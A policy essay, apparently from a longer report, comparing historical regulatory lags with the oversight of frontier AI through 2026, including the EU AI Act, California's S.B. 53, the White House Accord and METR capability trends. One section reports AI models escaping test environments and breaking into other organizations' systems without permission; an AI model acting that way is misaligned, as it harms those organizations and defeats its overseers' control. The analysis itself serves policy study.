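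Dickinson's main reason for restraint comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among many people. To regulate driverless cars well, a legislature would have to understand the sensors and software, local roads and weather, and how much risk each community will accept for convenience. Scientists have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about whether a daily drink is harmful. Dickinson sees little hope of doing better with AI tools that are a few years old, and he worries that a guess written into law is hard to remove.

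He also expects large firms to shape the rules and small ones to suffer from them. When Mississippi required social media services to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Instead of new rules, he would rely on existing law, which covers fraud, negligence and breach of contract whatever tool is used, and which judges can extend case by case.

The history of social media gives his view some support. He criticizes Section 230 for exempting one technology from the ordinary lawsuits he favours, and lawsuits have since won more from Meta than Congress has.

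But most of his history concerns books and magazines, where the authorities were often protecting themselves from criticism. General law did badly with machines and medicines, which are a harder test. The threat of lawsuits and prosecution had no measurable effect on steamboat explosions, and no law required anyone to test Elixir Sulfanilamide. FTX's customers fared better where a specific custody rule protected them. Lawsuits also come after the injury, and they do little for victims when the defendant is bankrupt or there are thousands of victims.

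The Red Flag Acts are an awkward example for his argument, though they ought to be his best one. They hindered cars because their wording was general.

Other legal scholars dispute that old categories fit. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that systems that generate text and images differ from earlier predictive software in how companies train them, what they produce and who supplies them, so rules built around the earlier kind miss a good deal. The paper still favors regulating uses and effects, which puts it closer to Dickinson than its title suggests. *Against AI Half Measures* is much further from Dickinson, objecting that lawmakers who go straight to mild guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. Anu Bradford (2024), a scholar of EU law, calls the choice between digital regulation and innovation false.

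Some advocates of restraint would settle for less than Dickinson wants. An article in Lawfare recommends temporary laws if legislators must act, though it suggests that doing nothing may often be best. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours lighter regulation, asks for expiry dates and compulsory reviews in AI rules. It bases its case on the "option value" of information, meaning that hard-to-reverse decisions are worth postponing until more is known.

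Acemoglu and Lensman use the same reasoning to argue for postponing the technology, whereas the Center wants to postpone the rule. Each side treats the mistake it wants to avoid as the one that is hard to undo, so the useful question in any particular case is which mistake really is. Thalidomide's injuries were permanent, while a few more months of review meant only that Americans went without a sedative. With early cars, the rule was hard to undo. Parliament took 31 years to free light vehicles from it, whereas NIH, which did not have to ask a legislature, loosened its guidelines within a few years.

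## The oversight of frontier AI in late 2026

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, spread faster than any technology in the earlier cases. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 700 million a year later and 900 million in February 2026. Counting other companies' products, more than a billion people now use AI, a number Facebook took eight years to reach.

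The lags below start from ChatGPT's release. OpenAI began charging software developers for access to an earlier model, GPT-3, in 2020, and counting from then would add about two years to each lag.

### Government testers who need permission

Britain and the United States announced testing institutes in early November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a task force set up earlier that year. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. Both had staff and a mandate to study dangerous models, so they count as safety institutions. They were announced less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

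Neither the American nor the British institute could force a developer to give it access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to theirs, but no law required them to. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the election that year, then delayed the bill once in government.

Both institutes later dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and stopped working on bias and free speech to concentrate on crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Neither had formal powers, so the changes affected what they study more than what they can do.

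The US government had a binding reporting rule for about a year. President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The first reports were due in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

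### Europe and China

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built a model, publish a summary of its training data and respect copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

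For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but they did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

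China acted two years earlier, with interim rules on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before opening the service to the public. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone on 31 August 2023, so for ordinary Chinese users the rules came about two weeks before the product. Officials had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

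China's assessments are the closest thing anywhere to premarket approval for AI, but they mostly cover content the state forbids. They would more reliably catch a chatbot that criticized the Communist Party than one that could help attack a power grid. The rules also exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the Chinese public. Like the American money-laundering rules for cryptocurrency, they came early and dealt with one kind of harm.

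### California, New York and Illinois

California's S.B. 1047 would have gone further than any American law now in force. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it and Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

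Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder bill, S.B. 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, roughly forty minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

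New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating weaker terms, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee organizations to verify AI risks.

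Federal action threatens the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft House bill that would have overridden them for three years, and reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

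### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign. The accord's name follows an executive order from the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, as described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

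*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the problems get fixed.

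The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed.

| By the end of | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
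| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls and try to convene the board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. All the pledges are voluntary, and Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has no statute to enforce. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

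Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight reaches (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). The steamboat law of 1838 had a similar weakness because owners paid their inspectors, although a judge had to appoint them. Under the Accord, each company hires its auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board.

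Companies have made such promises before. By September 2023, 15 had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included outside testing of models before release, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The new Accord is more specific about who should do the checking, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) still class it as voluntary commitments in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

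### What each body can compel

The table sorts these arrangements by the strongest thing each can force a developer to do.

| Strongest power | Body or rule | Who is bound | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | UK and US testing institutes | Nobody | Since 2023 |
| None | White House Accord | Nobody legally; six companies have signed | Since September 2026 |
| Disclosure | California's S.B. 53 | Largest frontier developers | Since January 2026 |
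| Disclosure | New York's RAISE Act | Largest frontier developers | From January 2027 |
| Outside audit | Illinois's audit law | Frontier developers | Soon |
| Halt | China's registration rules | Services open to the Chinese public | Since August 2023 |
| Halt | EU AI Act | Anyone supplying general-purpose models in the EU | Since August 2026 |
| Halt | US export controls | Developers whose models the Commerce Department restricts | Used in June 2026 |

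The new laws have produced few visible penalties. Local officials in China have warned or closed small websites that offered chatbots without registering. Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a fine against a frontier developer under its new rules, although the Commission has had the power to impose one for only four months. The Commission took more than two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act.

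Western governments have interrupted access to leading models using laws written for other purposes. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million the following year, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The US government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

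The Anthropic case shows that the American government can stop a release very quickly, but a developer has little way of knowing in advance what would lead to such an order or what evidence would get it lifted. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this "presidential regulation" and find it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

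### Were the break-ins a triggering disaster?

In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had reached real computer systems during tests. Anthropic reported four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which a Claude model got onto the internet from a test environment and entered another organization's systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models had gone beyond their test environments.

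These incidents only partly fit Thomas Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. They were unusual, and they revealed the possibility of serious harm. But nobody is known to have been injured, and the victims were scattered. The companies also knew first and decided when to tell the public, whereas people in Cincinnati saw the steamboat *Moselle* explode.

Existing law wasn't designed for incidents in which a model breaks into a company's computers but hurts nobody. S.B. 53 had been in force for seven months, but its definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on death, bodily injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a break-in like this probably falls outside it.

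The best evidence of a link between the disclosures and new measures is in the Accord's text. Companies are to make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects that language with the disclosures. The White House repeated the point when it announced the December deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that controls should ensure models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". The timing also fits, since the signing came 61 days after Anthropic's first disclosure, compared with the 73 days Congress took to pass a law after the *Moselle*.

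Most of the rest of the Accord had other origins. Companies had promised outside testing in 2023, and Illinois had enacted its audit law by July. The administration had restricted Anthropic's models in June, before any of Anthropic's disclosures. Whistleblowers and some chief executives were also warning that the race between companies needed limits. The incidents probably led to the clause on hacking and may have sped up the signing, much as the elixir deaths led to one section of a drug bill that already existed.

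Unlike the elixir deaths, they have not produced a federal law. Congress had several bills to choose from.

- Senate negotiators drafted a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate in mid-September to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the attempt failed.
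- Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that senators did not expect any of these three to move.
- Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, sought passage of his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 29 September, the day of the Accord. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, recounts.

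Kennedy and Warner both sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so their defeats are weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bills. The failure of the main negotiations matters more. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) adds that Trump remained opposed to regulation. In September 2026, bills had been drafted and alarming incidents had occurred, but Congress still did not act.

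The Accord may even have weakened the case for a law by giving officials something to cite instead. It allows that legislation might eventually make sense but does not call for it. Germany's government gave up on social media companies' promises only after an outside body had tested whether the companies kept them. The Accord has no comparable tester that the companies don't hire themselves.

### Proposals for a regulator

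In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) calls for a dedicated federal agency. He wrote it during the summer's last disclosures, but he cites current risks and growing public concern rather than any particular incident. He suggests five members instead of a single head because a group deliberates more. The commission would investigate, require regular reports from companies, write rules and impose civil penalties. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Congress might require a first report on the dangers within 90 days.

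Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license AI companies and whether those companies should fund the commission. Licensing power distinguished the Atomic Energy Commission and the post-1852 steamboat inspectors from weaker bodies. Without it, the commission would have to learn of a danger and then order a company to stop. Industry funding has a precedent in the fees that drug companies pay the FDA.

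Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, but he thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to make it so after recent Supreme Court decisions. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. An AI commission would therefore probably be as strict or lenient as the president wanted, as the SEC's change of course on cryptocurrency in 2025 suggests.

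A new agency might also be slow. Sunstein would make its rules go through the usual procedures, with public comment, judicial review and perhaps cost-benefit analysis. Matthew Wansley blames those steps for agencies' failure to regulate new risks while regulation is still politically easy. The emergency power would let the agency bypass them, and it may be the most important item on Sunstein's list.

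Some people in the industry prefer a self-regulatory body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in the summer of 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

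Ramzanali and Lenhart object that the comparison leaves out most of what makes FINRA work. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the SEC supervises it and approves its rules. AI has no equivalent of those laws or of the SEC. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. The American Medical Association's drug council had the same limitation a century ago, since it could influence only companies that wanted its approval. A voluntary body could still write useful technical standards, which an agency might later enforce.

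Ramzanali and Lenhart want a broader agency than Sunstein's, covering competition and personal data protection as well as safety testing and transparency. They argue that rules for a handful of frontier companies would miss the search engines, app stores and cloud services through which people reach AI. This is a strong argument, but a broad bill gives more industries a reason to oppose it, as when apple growers helped to hold up the 1938 drug law.

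Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people from AI unless Congress acts. The usual objection is that developers would face fifty sets of rules. Airlines made the same complaint in the 1920s when asking for federal inspectors, whereas some federal AI proposals would remove state rules and offer little in return. The frontier AI laws in California and New York are also similar enough that one compliance programme could cover much of both.

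Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democrats' victory in November will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

### Before or after scaling

The table applies the earlier measures to each rule that could bind a developer. Scale at oversight is the number of ChatGPT users at the time divided by one billion, a round figure for current AI use. This measure is rough because it omits other chatbots, and because the 2023 figure is monthly while the later ones are weekly.

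| Rule | Binding from | Lag from November 2022 | ChatGPT users | Scale at oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection order | March 2023 | 4 months | About 100 million | 10% |
| China's registration rules | August 2023 | 9 months | About 100 million | 10% |
| Biden's reporting rule, revoked 2025 | January 2024 | 14 months | About 100 million | 10% |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 months | 700 million | 70% |
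| California's S.B. 53 | January 2026 | 37 months | Over 800 million | Over 80% |
| US export controls on Anthropic | June 2026 | 42 months | Over 900 million | Over 90% |
| EU power to fine or withdraw models | August 2026 | 44 months | Over 900 million | Over 90% |

Oversight of frontier AI began early if existing law counts, as it did with cryptocurrency, but that law covered only part of the danger. If only dedicated Western rules that are still in force count, oversight began in August 2025 at the earliest, after the technology had reached hundreds of millions of people. If oversight also requires the power to punish breaches of those rules, it began in January 2026, when California gained that power. Oversight came after first commercial use under every definition here except China's treatment of its own chatbots, and after the first 100 million users under all of them.

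These percentages will fall as AI spreads, but even if all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people used it, California's law would have begun at about 10% of the eventual peak. American aviation had reached 0.0006% of its peak when its first federal law passed. By number of users, oversight of AI can no longer come as early as it did for aircraft.

Oversight that began in 2026 could look early if use is measured by the work AI agents do rather than by the number of users. Companies increasingly run AI models as agents that work for hours without a person present, and the amount of that work might grow a thousandfold while the number of users barely doubles.

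Whether oversight came early or late also depends on whether one considers the whole technology or its next product. American safety review came very late for medicines as a whole but in time for thalidomide. The EU's duties apply to each new general-purpose model when it goes on sale, and S.B. 53 requires developers to publish a safety report when they release one. Neither law requires official approval before release.

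## What past delays imply for AI timelines

The EU's first duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Congress took 12 years to regulate airlines and more than 30 to regulate steamboats, so the EU was fast by historical standards. Whether it was fast enough depends on how much AI improved in those 32 months and how much it will improve before the next rules arrive.

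According to an argument from 2013, legislatures will probably be too slow to control AI. Western governments tend to take one or more political cycles to respond to new technology. On this view, AI could advance for five years or longer without meaningful political control, especially if it made no obvious mistakes. The evidence for this came mostly from computing.

### Delays in computing

In the mid-1960s hobbyists found that they could make free long-distance calls by playing certain tones down the line. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, and federal agents began large-scale raids only in 1990. That is a lag of at least twenty years, but this count leaves out older fraud laws, which prosecutors used to convict the best-known phone hacker, John Draper, twice in the 1970s.

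High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within milliseconds, became possible around 1998 and grew quickly after 2005. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index briefly fell by about 9%. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that made exchanges pause trading in certain large companies' shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. The rules did not restrict high-frequency trading itself. The agency took 12 years to act counting from 1998, or five weeks counting from the crash.

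The lag for driverless cars depends even more on the starting date. Several completed a long desert race for the first time in 2005, and Nevada passed the first law about them in 2011, at Google's urging, six years after there was a working machine. But Google's driverless car business began charging passengers only in 2018, so measured from the start of paid service, as for steamboats and aircraft, the law came seven years before the technology.

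### Bans on harmful products

*Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) compares when many countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and when they required drivers to wear seatbelts. A country's level of economic development was often a poor predictor of early bans. Countries that banned one product early were not much more likely to ban another early.

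This undermines any attempt to estimate a country's typical lag and apply it to AI. If a government's record on asbestos is a poor guide to its record on leaded petrol, the American record on steamboats can't be a good guide to American policy on AI.

Bans also come at the end of a long process. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The European Environment Agency reports that its lead emissions peaked in the mid-1970s, at about 200,000 tonnes a year in both the United States and Europe, and that nearly all countries had phased out the fuel by 2012. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. American regulators started cutting the lead content of petrol in the 1970s, but the United States didn't ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Measuring the delay by the date of the ban therefore overstates how long regulators took to act.

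### Technologies now spread faster

Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, fitted growth curves to 1,750 national records covering 112 technologies. A technology takes about 4.4 ÷ k years to climb from 10% to 90% of its eventual peak, where k is the steepness of its curve. The median k rose from 0.10 for the oldest technology (1743) to 0.61 for the newest (2011), so the climb shortened from 44 years to 7.2.

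Aviation's 12-year lag did little harm because flying spread slowly. A product that goes from a niche to near saturation in 7.2 years could do so well within a lag that long. Greene and colleagues also found that technologies spread faster when they are small, standardized, adopted by individuals, and need no feedstock. A chatbot fits that description fairly well. The year of launch predicts speed only loosely, though, because no combination of factors in the study explained more than 32% of the variation.

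Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, studied how long 31 technologies took to reach 139 countries. The average delay fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Shorter delays make it harder for a cautious country to learn from a less cautious one. Americans learned from West Germans' experience with thalidomide, but ChatGPT reached both countries on the same day.

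### The doubling calculation

A short formula shows how much a lag matters when a technology improves at a steady exponential rate.

Growth during the lag = 2^(12L ÷ d)

L is the lag in years and d is the number of months in which capability doubles. The best-known estimate of d comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times people on software tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days (about 6.46 months) over the whole record and 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023.

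| Lag | Years | Growth if d = 6.46 | Growth if d = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's first duties for AI models | 2.7 | 31 times | 170 times |
| The 2013 argument | 5 | 625 times | 16,000 times |
| Aviation, 1926 Act | 12 | 5 million times | 12 billion times |
| Steamboats, 1838 Act | 31 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Steamboats, 1852 Act in force | 46 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10³⁸ |

The first row describes something that has already happened, and the faster rate applies to it because that rate covers the same years. At that rate, the length of tasks that models could complete grew about 170-fold between ChatGPT's release and the start of the EU's duties.

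The extrapolations in the lower rows are not meaningful. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of roughly 12 hours. Even at the slower rate, 12 years of growth would produce a model that could do a job that takes one person about 30,000 years. Nobody could test that, and something would interrupt the trend long before then.

The doubling time is better used to estimate when models will reach a stated level. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is 32 months at the faster rate and 48 at the slower. Counting from February 2026, models would reach that level in October 2028 or February 2030. A lag as long as aviation's, starting at the same time, would last until 2038.

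### What the time horizon leaves out

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The individual estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at one doubling every 4.3 months, that would shift a predicted date by only about five months. Errors in the doubling time matter more over long lags. If the doubling time were 10% longer, horizons would grow about 6,600-fold over five years instead of 16,000-fold.

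Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that part of the early growth in horizons took less improvement in AI than it seemed to.

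A larger problem is that most of METR's original tasks were ones a computer could check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

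Real jobs show a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

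A ratio of 33 is only about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would trail the extrapolation by about 22 months at the faster doubling rate and by less than three years at the slower one. Naam says the gap is growing, in which case the delay would be longer.

The time horizon also doesn't measure harm. A model that can work a hundred times longer is not a hundred times as dangerous. Danger could barely rise for years and then jump when a model becomes able to do one particular thing, such as help a novice make a pathogen. Harm can also grow even if the product doesn't improve, as it did when more pregnant women took thalidomide. For a lag in responding to this kind of harm, the number of users is a better measure than capability.

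### Forecasts and the companies' own expectations

Recent forecasts have often been too cautious. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave a median forecast of about 24 hours for AI's time horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about half her median. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains why the forecast now looked too low.

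The companies expect AI to speed up its own development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

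Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that line. Her evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

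Cotra then estimates how much AI must be helping the researchers. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently researchers use that power. Faster research improves only the efficiency, so doubling overall progress requires efficiency to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she puts the current figure at around ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

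This estimate depends heavily on the squaring step. If labour counted for two thirds of research progress instead of half, the range of four to nine would become about three to five. Cotra's larger point would still hold, because researchers are getting several times as much done in either case. If that help keeps compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

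Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously did. But he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because laboratories might run short of computing power for experiments. A doubling of progress without such a shortage rules out the most pessimistic views, though the shortage could still come later.

METR's other work also gives reasons for caution. In a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people used either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make training software run faster. Those with the newer model needed 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares one model with a later one on a single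 task, so it can't confirm or refute the figure of ten.

The forecasts differ by years, whereas the older delays lasted decades. Even if Cotra's extrapolation is too fast and Naam's objection adds three years, AI could still automate much of AI research before a government as slow as Congress was with aviation could pass its first AI law.

### Does AI really face the same lag?

European and American officials already have powers to halt an AI model, so the 2013 argument's assumption that governments start from nothing does not hold here. For a regulator with authority over each new model, the relevant lag is the length of an investigation, which is months or years rather than decades.

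*Law Proofing the Future* goes further and concludes that judges applying general law should set the pace however fast technology moves. But by the doubling formula, a two-year lawsuit spans 5.6 doublings at the faster rate, so by the time of judgment models could handle tasks almost 50 times as long as the model in the dispute could. A ruling about negligence would still apply to the newer models, but a ruling about which precautions were reasonable might not.

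Lawmakers can also move quickly after a disaster. Congress passed the first steamboat law 73 days after the *Moselle* exploded. At the current rate of improvement, AI's time horizon would grow by about half in 73 days, which would not amount to a loss of control. But this is reassuring only if the disaster is visible, traceable and survivable. A system that caused no obvious accident would not prompt legislators to act this quickly.

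Governments could use AI themselves. Much of a regulator's work is reading submissions, checking technical claims and drafting text, and models are good at parts of it. If agencies adopted AI as quickly as laboratories do, the gap between agencies and laboratories might stop widening. But AI cannot shorten a public comment period or supply a missing vote in the Senate. Choosing what a rule should require also takes judgment, where METR found models weakest. No study has measured whether AI makes regulation faster.

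Competition pushes the other way, partly by limiting what outsiders can learn. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It may well be right about the risk, but legislators cannot check the public version's most important claim, so they have to trust METR or wait.

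Rivalry can also undermine the precautions developers take. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. The danger is greatest when the competitors are closely matched. The model shows that this is possible, but it doesn't establish that AI companies behave this way.

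The strongest reason to worry about even a short lag is that some harms may be irreversible. Steamboat inspectors, the FDA and aviation regulators all improved their rules after people died, and society survived each failure. If an AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a government that usually acts within three years could still be too late to prevent one in the second year.

The 2013 argument is therefore about right for new, dedicated legislation but too pessimistic about political control in general. Governments may not know enough to decide when to stop a release.

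### How far to trust historical comparisons

Every estimate here is based on technologies that differ from AI, and scholars disagree about whether such comparisons are useful. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it gives people a vocabulary for describing strategic rivalry, helps them avoid policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also sees value in learning that a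 nuclear policy would not work for AI.

The best cautionary example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. They expect rivals to see any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage the same way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other.

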